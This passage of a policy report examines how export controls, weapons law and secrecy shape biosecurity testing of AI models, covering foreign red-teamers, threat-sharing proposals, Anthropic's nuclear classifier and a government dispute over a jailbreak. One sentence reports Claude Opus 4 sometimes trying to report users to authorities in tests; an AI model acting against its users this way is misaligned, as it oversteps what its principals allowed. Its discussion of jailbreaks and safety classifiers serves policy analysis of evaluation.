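An American red-teamer who gets a model to describe steps towards modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon might worry that she has illegally assisted in designing one. Bloomfield and colleagues think her work should be legal, which seems right, because nobody in the exercise is trying to make a weapon. But BIS had given no explicit guidance when they wrote, and violations can lead to prison. A developer can avoid deemed exports by using only American testers, but the ban on assisting weapon design applies specifically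 to Americans.

### A test with three foreign experts

Suppose a developer in San Francisco plans to release a model in six weeks. An American employee leads the biological tests, working with a British colleague in the same office, a Canadian contractor in Toronto and a South African virologist at a nearby university. The British colleague and the virologist are on temporary visas. Britain and Canada belong to the Australia Group, but South Africa does not.

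The table shows what might happen when she shares prompts and results with them. It assumes that the developer has no licences yet.

| Material | Recipient | Regime that may apply | Licence needed? | Likely delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts copied from published papers | Any of the three | Probably neither | No | None |
| Confidential prompts and answers on producing a listed pathogen | British colleague | EAR (deemed export) | Usually not | Only the time to classify the material |
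| The same | Canadian contractor | EAR (ordinary export) | Usually not | Only the time to classify the material |
| The same | South African virologist | EAR (deemed export) | Probably, from BIS | A month or more |
| Confidential prompts and answers on adapting an agent for military use | British colleague | ITAR (deemed export) | Yes, from DDTC | A month or more |
| The same | Canadian contractor | ITAR (ordinary export) | Yes, from DDTC | A month or more |
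| The same | South African virologist | ITAR (deemed export) | Yes, from DDTC | A month or more |

The ITAR have exemptions for Britain and Canada, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents. The developer therefore needs permission to share the most sensitive results with a close ally, just as it does with a country outside the Group.

If the British colleague questions the model himself, the answer on his screen may be a deemed export by the developer, even though no human sent it. If the Canadian contractor forwards a file on producing a pathogen to the virologist, the developer can't rely on the fact that the export to Canada needed no licence, because an export to South Africa probably does.

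The team might test the model in the first week. In the second, the American lead might realise that some answers may fall under the ITAR and apply for permission to share them. If DDTC takes a month, she will hear back at about the time of the release, too late for her British colleague to check the results or help repair the safeguards. The developer can postpone the release, leave the foreign experts out, or share the results and risk a penalty.

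The delay need not recur with every model, because both agencies can issue multiyear authorisations for repeated transfers of specified information to named recipients. A large developer with a stable team could obtain these well before a release, so the problem is smaller than it appears from the table. The authorisations are less useful to a small evaluator that hires a different specialist for each project. They may also fail to cover a result that nobody anticipated in the application, which could easily be the most worrying one.

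Foreign government testers may have an easier route under the EAR. The GOV exception covers transfers to a foreign agency that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence, as long as the information is for official use. UK AISI might qualify, but a private British consultancy doing the same tests for a developer probably wouldn't. The consultancy could often rely on Britain's membership of the Australia Group instead.

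### The weapons treaty and criminal law

Uplift studies also raise the worry, noted in the *International AI Safety Report*, of breaching the weapons treaties. Strictly speaking, the Biological Weapons Convention binds governments rather than individual researchers. Its members promise never to develop, produce or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to help other states make them.

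The treaty therefore permits or forbids work with the same dangerous agent depending on the work's purpose. Asking a chatbot questions creates no agent, and growing harmless bacteria in a proxy task is also fairly clearly peaceful. Doubt about a study's purpose grows as the study becomes more realistic. If a government institute asked novices to make a dangerous pathogen with a chatbot's help, it could say the purpose was protective, but other governments might not believe it. The treaty has no inspectors who could settle the matter.

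Private researchers have to worry about the national laws that implement the treaty. In the United States, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, punishable by up to life in prison. The Act exempts bona fide research and protective work, so an honest uplift study should be lawful, but some uncertainty remains because a prosecutor would judge its purpose afterwards. The Act does not seem well suited to AI models in any case. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), a survey of laws the government might use to regulate AI, ranks it among the "somewhat less promising" ones.

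Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 raises a different problem because it covers information as well as weapons. Section 58 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A file of a model's most dangerous answers might well qualify. In 2019, Parliament added academic research to the Act as a reasonable excuse. A company's safety test is probably a reasonable excuse too, but the Act does not list it.

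Clearer laws would reassure researchers and might allow somewhat more realistic proxy tasks. But no sensible reform would let novices try to build a real weapon, so the main gap in the evidence would remain.

### OpenAI's request and the evidence of obstruction

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) invited the public to propose regulatory reforms that would promote AI. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied in October. He wrote mostly about electricity, factories and government procurement, but he also asked for relief from export rules that impede safety testing. He asked the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls either to give general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work, or to confirm that companies don't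 need them, so that companies could test their models with vetted staff without a long licensing process.

This request is fairly weak evidence that the obstacles are real, though Bloomfield and colleagues take it as a sign that they are, because OSTP had asked for complaints about regulation and OpenAI stood to gain from looser rules. Lehane gave no example of a biological test that the rules had delayed or prevented, and Bloomfield and colleagues don't describe one either. They report that developers regularly work with outside evaluators, including UK AISI, so the rules evidently don't keep all foreign experts out.

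The rules might still do harm that outsiders can't see, because a developer that leaves a Canadian off a call, or sends a British evaluator a summary instead of the full transcript, has little reason to announce it. The best evidence would be developers' own records of how often they excluded someone, cut a test or waited for a licence. Without those records, the legal problem is much better established than its effect on testing.

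Lehane also asked the Justice Department to give responsible companies immunity for testing whether their models produce child sexual abuse material. He made no such request for biological tests. This may mean that OpenAI's lawyers worried more about export licences than about prosecution under weapons law, though a short policy submission is weak evidence for this.

He also wanted the government to exempt sensitive technical data that companies volunteer to CAISI from the Freedom of Information Act, and he wanted CAISI to report on its testing every year. OpenAI was therefore asking to share results more freely with testers it had vetted while keeping the underlying data from the public. Easier testing might improve the company's own assessment but still leave outsiders unable to check it.

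### Guidance, safe harbours and their abuse

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the agencies begin by issuing guidance. BIS and DDTC would confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve the national interest, explain which licences suit them and guarantee a decision within a set time. BIS would also state that such evaluations don't need a licence under the ban on Americans assisting weapons work. This last step looks easy to justify, because it would release no controlled information and American researchers would no longer have to fear that they were breaking the law by doing their jobs.

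Their second proposal is a safe harbour, a narrow exemption for people who meet certain conditions. Under an EAR exception and a matching ITAR exemption, approved organisations could share controlled information with foreign specialists without applying each time. The possible conditions include:

- limiting the exemption to nationals of specified low-risk countries;
- screening the people involved and requiring the organisation to have biosecurity protocols;
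- keeping records of evaluations for the government to review;
- regular audits.

They also want the agencies to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which developers usually run at the same time. Lehane's request was broader, since it extended to "other sensitive domains" and the only safeguard it mentioned was vetted personnel.

People could use the exemption for purposes other than safety testing. A company might describe ordinary work on a biology product as safety testing. A foreign intelligence service might place someone at an approved evaluator, where the files would be unusually valuable because experts had already picked out the most dangerous answers and recorded which safeguards failed. Records and audits could show who had received a file, but only after the recipient had read it. Screening people beforehand is better protection, and arguably also better than relying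 on nationality, since a developer can currently give the same file to any American, vetted or not, without an export licence.

Limiting the exemption to low-risk countries would reduce the danger, but it would also remove much of the benefit under the EAR. In the San Francisco example, the British and Canadian experts usually need no EAR licence already, and the South African virologist might not qualify for the exemption. The main gain would be under the ITAR, where all three now need permission. But ITAR data relates most directly to weapons, so the exemption would help testers most with the material that would do the most harm if it leaked. For that material, a guaranteed decision within days might be wiser than a general exemption, because it would fix most of the timing problem and still let officials refuse.

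Developers can also adopt technology control plans without waiting for new rules. These plans, already used by universities, national laboratories and defence companies, combine staff screening, training, restricted access and logs of who has seen what. Just Security recommends them for AI developers, whose foreign employees may use internal models that don't yet have the safeguards of the public versions. A plan doesn't replace a required licence, but it can keep controlled answers from people who lack one while letting them do other work.

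### Liability as a reason to test

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that export controls can encourage testing as well as hinder it. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the company may be responsible for an unlicensed export. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to test what its model will reveal before releasing it.

There is some evidence that models reveal controlled information. The Law Reform Institute, which Schnabel heads and where Khawam works, had an ITAR expert help test public models from four leading American developers. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to get around the safeguards. However, they didn't build anything to check whether the answers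 were correct, and they kept the categories secret, so readers can't tell whether any of them involved biology. The finding also comes from people campaigning for the agencies to act, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test without knowing the categories.

It is also uncertain whether this liability exists. Just Security calls the developer the most defensible choice of exporter when it also runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to add. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company might be liable even if a user had tricked the model. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it unsettled whether a provider exports anything at all by answering a foreigner's prompt. If courts decided that it doesn't, developers would no longer risk liability for public chatbots, but they would still face the existing rules when they sent test results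 to a foreign evaluator.

Strict liability encourages companies to test, because ignorance is no defence, but criminal liability may discourage it. Prosecutors have to show that a violation was wilful, and a test report that warned of controlled answers would help them prove that the company knew. A badly advised company might therefore choose not to test. A safe harbour could bar prosecutors from using good-faith test results against a company that promptly fixed the problem. Bloomfield and colleagues don't propose this protection, but it would fit their aim of making evaluation easier without giving companies a reason to neglect it.

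### What the agencies did in 2026

By early December 2026, the Commerce Department did not appear to have issued the guidance or the licence exception that Bloomfield and colleagues wanted, though it had acted on other AI controls. In June it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and two weeks later it exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for one of them, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Commerce can evidently clear a company's foreign staff quickly and as a group, but this exemption covered access to one model and did not create a general rule for sharing biological test results.

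In November, the Commerce Department issued a large new rule on advanced chips. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) highlights changes to who may buy, make and remotely use the chips. The rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but the answers a model gives are still subject to the older rules on biological know-how.

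It is unclear whether the State Department did anything in 2026 to make ITAR-controlled test results easier to share. Either agency could have approved individual developers' applications, and outsiders would not normally know.

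## The case for sharing secrets with cleared companies and evaluators

Looser export rules would help developers share their own test results, but would not give them the government's knowledge of likely attackers. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that companies lack the classified intelligence on states and terrorist groups, while governments lack the records of suspicious use and a full understanding of the models. They want cleared people from both sides to study the two kinds of evidence together.

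Hersman and Nelson mainly object to developers' threat models, the accounts of who might attack and how. They think developers worry too much about one person releasing a virus and too little about states, organised groups, and chemical or explosive attacks. Making a nerve agent takes different steps from making a virus, so an AI model that passes a test for pandemic risk might still help someone make a nerve agent. To judge whether its model would help a state weapons programme, a company has to guess what is difficult for such a programme, which an intelligence agency may already know.

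They also suspect that developers have backed away from safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to fulfil them. This is less convincing, since competition would explain the retreat just as well. Their opening story doesn't help their case much either. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a box of test tubes into a briefing for officials, held beside the White House. The tubes held ingredients for a pandemic agent, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Casagrande was a private expert, far from a novice, and he apparently needed no secrets to inform the government.

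Pooling the evidence could expose a plot that neither side would notice alone. But it would not reveal attackers who have drawn no attention, and it would help only as far as the intelligence on actors is accurate.

### What a threat fusion centre would pool

Hersman set out a detailed plan in July 2026, just after a dispute that had damaged trust between the government and the industry. On 12 June the government had forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to only a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks both sides were improvising and would handle a biological scare worse, because they have even less practice in sharing biological threat information.

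Her answer is an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which government and company staff would combine their information and run classified tests of frontier models. Companies would contribute:

- patterns of behaviour by suspicious users;
- high-risk prompts and the model's answers to them;
- findings about what their models can do;
- questions about whether some piece of information is too hazardous to release;
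- evidence that foreign actors are targeting or misusing their systems.

Companies would share information with the government, except proprietary information and any logs that identify users. In return, the government would give them threat intelligence they could use to design safeguards and choose what to test.

Hersman expects a small permanent staff. A core of cleared experts would do most of the work, and others would join on rotation or secondment from companies and agencies. Some outsiders would get a "one-time read-on", which lets a person see a particular secret without giving them lasting access. Companies would share the costs, partly because the government cannot match their salaries.

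Warnings would reach people without clearances through "tear lines". An analyst writes the full secret report at the top of a page and a less sensitive version below a line, and the agency shares only the lower part. Suppose an informant tells an agency that a group has begun looking for help with a toxin. Sharing the full report might expose the informant. Below the line, the analyst could write only that certain combinations of questions deserve attention. A company's safety team could search users' prompts for those combinations and send back the suspicious ones with the users' details removed. The centre's analysts might recognise something in them that the company could not.

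At that point they would probably want to know who the user was. Hersman would keep logs that identify users out of the centre and separate the centre from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. These protections are reasonable because without them a company would be giving the state ongoing access to information about its customers. But someone outside the centre would then have to obtain the user's name, presumably through the courts. The centre would therefore be better at improving safeguards and spotting trends than at catching a particular person.

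Hersman also wants a firewall to stop officials from using the shared data to punish companies. After the events of June, few companies would join without one. But a company could then report an embarrassing finding to the centre to put it out of a regulator's reach. Letting officials still act on a reported finding if they also learn of it independently would remove most of that incentive.

### Four proposals compared

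Three policy institutes have made related proposals. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would give the job to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. *Beyond Corporate Promises* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that existing agencies share more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) makes its proposal in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025).

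| Proposal | Who would be in charge | How information would move | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hersman | A new centre that government and companies govern together | Both ways, through cleared staff and tear lines | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, starting with biology |
| Rosen and Covino | ODNI, working with CAISI | Separate channels for different levels of classification | Mostly cyberattacks and theft of models |
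| CSET | Existing agencies, with CAISI or the export-control bureau receiving sensitive reports | Intelligence to companies, and much of the companies' evidence to the public | Security, risk assessment and transparency |
| CNAS | CAISI, as lead agency for AI risks | Mainly from companies to government, voluntarily at first | Early warning for policymakers |

Rosen and Covino divide the work sensibly. ODNI would gather classified intelligence, and CAISI would gather reports from companies and outside evaluators. But they designed the system largely for cyber defence, where a warning lets someone patch the vulnerable software. Biological threats often have no equivalent fix, though a warning can still lead a company to tighten its safeguards or an agency to open an investigation.

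CSET is the most cautious of the four about secrecy. It accepts that some intelligence must not be shared because it would reveal sources or methods. But it also warns that excessive secrecy could cause mistrust abroad, and it wants companies to publish enough of their evidence for outside experts to form their own opinions. It suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security might receive sensitive reports, which looks unwise for biology. The bureau enforces the export controls, so a developer unsure whether its results are controlled would have good reason to avoid it.

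CNAS has less faith in goodwill. It says a frontier developer's lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive assessments, because of possible liability and regulation. The company is unnamed and the report is second-hand, but it is more direct evidence of obstruction than a general request for looser rules. CNAS also notes that openness can make a company look worse than competitors that stay silent. Critics attacked Anthropic when it disclosed that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the authorities, and researchers later found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

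A confidential channel would reduce that penalty, though companies could still choose not to use it. CNAS therefore wants officials to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails. Hersman instead proposes incentives, such as relief from liability and from export controls.

### How Anthropic and NNSA turned secrets into a safeguard

The best evidence that such an arrangement can work comes from nuclear weapons. In April 2024 NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government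 use. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic did not publish the findings.

After about a year of testing, the partners started work on a safeguard. Anthropic could not see the classified information that made certain questions worrying, and NNSA could not see Anthropic's users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they worked around both restrictions:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's team to have it.
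2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically, much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, so that nobody had to hand over a real user's conversation.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then revised the classifier and they repeated the cycle.

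NNSA only had to tell Anthropic which conversations were worrying, without explaining the physics behind an indicator, for Anthropic to be able to build a safeguard.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) repeated the company's headline figure of 96% accuracy in testing. In those tests, the classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the worrying ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

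We can use these three numbers to estimate roughly how much of the test set was harmless. The only errors were missed worrying prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the share of worrying prompts. That share is 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If the test used all of them, perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

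Even a small false-alarm rate matters a great deal in real use, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is harmless. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on the subject and 20 of them are worrying. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the worrying ones would find 19. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. Its overall accuracy would be 99%, which is higher than the published figure, but that percentage is almost useless for estimating the workload.

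Something like this happened on a small scale when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic handled this with a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that they were harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately worrying prompts, which a careful attacker would avoid. Anthropic published no error rates for live traffic, and at the time of the announcement it was monitoring only a percentage of that traffic.

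Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises the more basic objection that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets in its training, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless. She calls the promise "security theater". But a model might work out something dangerous from public sources, as Howard Morland did for his article on the hydrogen bomb. Zhang and Henderson mention a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. NNSA spent a year testing whether Claude can do anything comparable, and the answer is not public. The published accuracy figures measure how well the classifier recognises a worrying question, not how much Claude's answer would help.

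### What would carry over to biology

Anthropic hopes others will copy the arrangement in other areas of national security. The use of artificial prompts would probably transfer best. A biodefence agency could provide a few examples of worrying requests and a developer could generate hundreds of variations, without either having to show the other its files.

The list of indicators would be harder to write for biology because expertise is spread across universities, hospitals, companies, health agencies and defence laboratories, and no agency could speak for the field as NNSA does for nuclear weapons.

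This also means developers need the government less. A company that wants to know whether a request about a virus is worrying can hire a civilian virologist, who can explain her reasoning to the engineers. The government could add mainly knowledge about people and programmes, such as how a group disguised its purchases, which problems it failed to solve, or what a state's scientists were trying to make. That could change which requests a company watches for, but it is a narrower contribution than NNSA's.

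False alarms would also be a bigger problem for a biology classifier than for a nuclear one. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, whereas students, doctors and drug companies often ask about infection and toxins. If a biology classifier screened 100 times as many harmless conversations, the same false-alarm rate would produce 100 times as many false alarms. Many would concern legitimate work that closely resembles dangerous work.

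A leaked list would also do more damage in biology, because the materials are harder to control. It would be an attention hazard because it would point attackers to the requests that most worry the government. A fusion centre should therefore probably give developers broad categories where it can, even if this makes their classifiers less precise.

### Who does the classified testing

The American government began to divide up this work in October 2024, when President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum. Axios describes it as a call for the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings. The memorandum made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. It assigned classified tests on cyberattacks to the National Security Agency, and nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department,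 acting mainly through NNSA. For chemical and biological threats, it asked only for a pilot project at the Energy Department and a roadmap for classified evaluations. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

Both were due after President Trump had taken office, and it is unclear whether the memorandum still has any effect. His own memorandum of 5 June 2026 addresses some of the same issues. Hersman says it focuses on cyber threats and treats partnerships with companies case by case. It gave agencies 120 days to set up arrangements for sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and vetting staff, and she hoped these would include her centre. If the period began on 5 June, it ended in early October. It is not clear that anything like the centre resulted.

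The basic division of labour has lasted better than the document. CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations, and agencies with secret data run the classified ones. In July 2025 CSET urged CAISI and the national laboratories to continue evaluating chemical and biological risks with classified datasets, building on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy Departments. So some such work was apparently under way, but outsiders have no results to judge it by.

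The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is supposed to connect the two parts. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH matters most for biology because it brings in civilian scientists. But companies have no seats on the taskforce, so it can help officials interpret a model's answers without telling the developer what it has learned about attackers.

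CAISI's agreements of May 2026 partly fill this gap by allowing testing in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that both had recently renegotiated theirs. All of these agreements are voluntary. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns as the subjects of the reviews. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* gives no figure for how many of CAISI's evaluations concerned biology. CAISI has since stopped publishing its assessments, so the number may not become public soon.

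Rosen and Covino also point out that the agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release, while companies often use their most capable models internally first. A thief or a malicious employee might get hold of such a model before anyone with access to threat intelligence has tested it.

### Slow clearances and excluded experts

Hersman concedes that clearing private-sector staff will remain slow, and that the cleared group will stay small and consist only of US citizens. IAPS's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes a similar problem in emergencies, when days matter but government hiring typically takes months. A developer deciding whether to release a model has a few weeks. Rosen and Covino propose a reserve corps of experts whom the government clears in advance and calls up when it needs them. That would help if officials could predict which experts they will need.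 A surprising result on an obscure toxin might require one of a handful of specialists, and the reserve may not include any of them.

The restriction to US citizens is more serious. In the San Francisco example, the British colleague could see the developer's most sensitive results once the State Department approved. A fusion centre would normally exclude him from its classified work, however long he waited. Hersman suggests linking the centre to UK AISI and perhaps later to the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This might let the Canadian contractor take part again, at least through his own government, but not the South African virologist.

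Small developers would have trouble joining as well. They can't easily lend staff to the government for a year, pay for secure rooms, or rely on a partner like Amazon to get a model into a top secret network. CSET suggests using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a point of contact for national security agencies, but the Forum had six members in July 2025. A start-up outside it may have a capable model without knowing what the larger companies have learned. If the start-up also releases the model's weights, a classifier will do little good, because users can run the model without it.

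For these reasons, lowering the classification of the information may be a better use of effort than clearing more people. An indicator list that any vetted developer can read would inform more companies than a dozen new clearances, and these can include foreign and small companies. According to FedScoop, Anthropic claims that other companies could easily adopt its nuclear classifier. Officials would have to write such lists regularly and accept that some will leak.

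### Dependence on the government

A company that relies on an agency for threat information can lose it for reasons unrelated to biology. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

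It is unclear what then happened to the nuclear partnership. The order may have been less complete than it sounded, since The Next Web reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's blacklist. If the partnership ended, the classifier could keep running, but NNSA would no longer update the indicators or check the labels. The government also stood to lose access to Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people and is one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

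A developer that depends on classified briefings to meet its own safety commitments may also hesitate to challenge an agency's judgement about a model or to refuse a military contract. Hersman's plan for joint governance would give companies some influence over the centre, but it would not stop a president from ordering the agencies to leave. Congress could make the arrangement more durable by establishing it in law. Rosen and Covino recommend this for CAISI, along with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

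### Findings that staff cannot explain

Suppose the centre finds that a model gives unusually useful help with a problem that, according to a secret file, once stopped a state's weapons programme. The developer's two cleared employees know that the answer is dangerous and why. They can tell their colleagues to block a certain kind of request, but they can't say what makes it worse than similar ones. The engineers will have trouble testing the fix, since an attacker could rephrase the request in ways that only someone who had read the file would recognise. Their chief executive may have to decide whether to delay a lucrative release on the word of two people who can't show her the evidence.

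NNSA's method deals with part of this problem, because engineers can improve a classifier without knowing the reasons behind the labels. It works less well for a release decision, where the reasons matter. A board would want to know how confident the agency is, how old its information is, and whether a small group would face the programme's problem at all, but a tear line usually removes those details.

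Mistakes would also be harder to find. In the botulinum case of 2013, other laboratories discovered the error because they eventually got hold of the organism. If an agency has misread a secret file, the developer's own scientists may be best placed to notice the mistake, but most of them would never see the file. Hersman proposes lowering the classification of shared material after a set time, so that some errors could be found later, though probably not before the model's release.

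## The case for public evidence and independent checking

A chief executive who delays a release on the word of two cleared employees can ask them how sure they are, but people outside the company can't. Several American policy and civil liberties groups argue that an assessment outsiders can't check deserves limited trust, whoever made it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies this argument to the US government's secret tests. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the federation also complains that companies' safety claims depend entirely on tests they ran themselves or bought from vendors they chose. This complaint overlooks the testing by CAISI and UK AISI, but it fairly describes much of what the public can read.

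Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. A careful assessor approves 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones, so its approval should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.3%. If political or commercial pressure leads the assessor to approve 80% of the dangerous models, its approval lowers the estimate only to 8.6%. If the outsider thinks the two kinds of assessor are equally likely, the estimate is about 5.5%. Improving the testing in secret doesn't change that estimate, because the outsider can't see the improvement.

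Few of these critics want the test questions published. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the government's benchmarks will stay classified and wants a second set of experts to look at them. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify a benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The critics are mostly responding to what the US government did between June and December 2026.

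### A secret threshold for cyber capabilities

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others.

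The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help the government choose those partners. The partners might be banks or power companies that want to find their own weak points first. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

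None of this tests whether a model helps anyone make a pathogen. The order still matters for biology because a government that wanted to test for biological risk in secret could now copy its procedure. Hersman and CSET already want classified testing for biological and chemical risks, though by bodies other than the NSA.

The precedent is worrying because real attacks can expose flaws in cyber tests but rarely in biological ones. Hackers attack computer networks every day, so if the NSA's benchmark misses an important skill, someone will probably use a model for it and the victims will find out. Biological attacks are so rare that a bad test could stay in use for years without being exposed, so outside critics would have to find more of the flaws. Defenders of secrecy can answer that a leaked biological test would also do more harm than a leaked cyber test, since human biology can't be patched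 like software. Both points are right, and they favour checking by a small number of people who can see the questions.

### CAISI stops publishing

The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing came about a week after the President signed the order. Hindustan Times, which carried the *Wall Street Journal*'s story, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials behind the instruction. In response, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was "working closely together", but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

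The story's unnamed sources described a struggle over who would control the testing of models. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say for himself and his allies, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked for it to have more money and responsibility. OpenAI benefits from having a civilian tester that can publicly vouch for its models, but its support does suggest that CAISI's publications hadn't been hurting developers much.

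No law required the reports, so officials could stop them with an instruction. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements between the companies and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did not provide for public transparency.

CAISI's silence also makes its work hard to judge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports, from two sources, that CAISI was still testing frontier models. It also notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have found many vulnerabilities and reported them privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether its testing is poor or its findings are just unpublished.

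### The dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June the Commerce Department's export controls also took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. The controls covered access by foreigners, but a company that serves the public over the internet can't easily tell which users are foreign nationals, so it may have to withdraw a model from everyone to comply.

Accounts of the danger differed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak.

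Both accounts could be true. A model can be very good at hacking even if the trick that gets past its safeguards unlocks little of that ability. To decide whether the government overreacted, an outsider would want to know how often the trick worked, what it unlocked, whether competing models gave the same help without any trick, and how long a repair would take. These are ordinary experimental questions, and the government had the means to answer at least some of them. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities.

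The tests apparently had little influence. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among people with access to the President, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, his former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. It says CAISI also played only a minor part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. If that is right, giving both sides the same test results might not have prevented the dispute. But publishing the results would have made them more embarrassing to ignore and let outsiders check Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow.

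Secrecy had a good justification for the first few days, because describing a jailbreak that still works helps anyone who wants to use it. That reason mostly stops applying once the company has fixed the problem, so a short account of the evidence could have been published after the models became available again.

A similar dispute about biology would probably be harder to resolve. In June both sides could run the model against test software and see what it broke. If officials feared that a jailbreak had made a model useful to someone cultivating a pathogen, no lawful experiment could directly settle whether they were right. The company and the government would be arguing over proxy tasks and intelligence that the company couldn't see.

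### A framework the public cannot read

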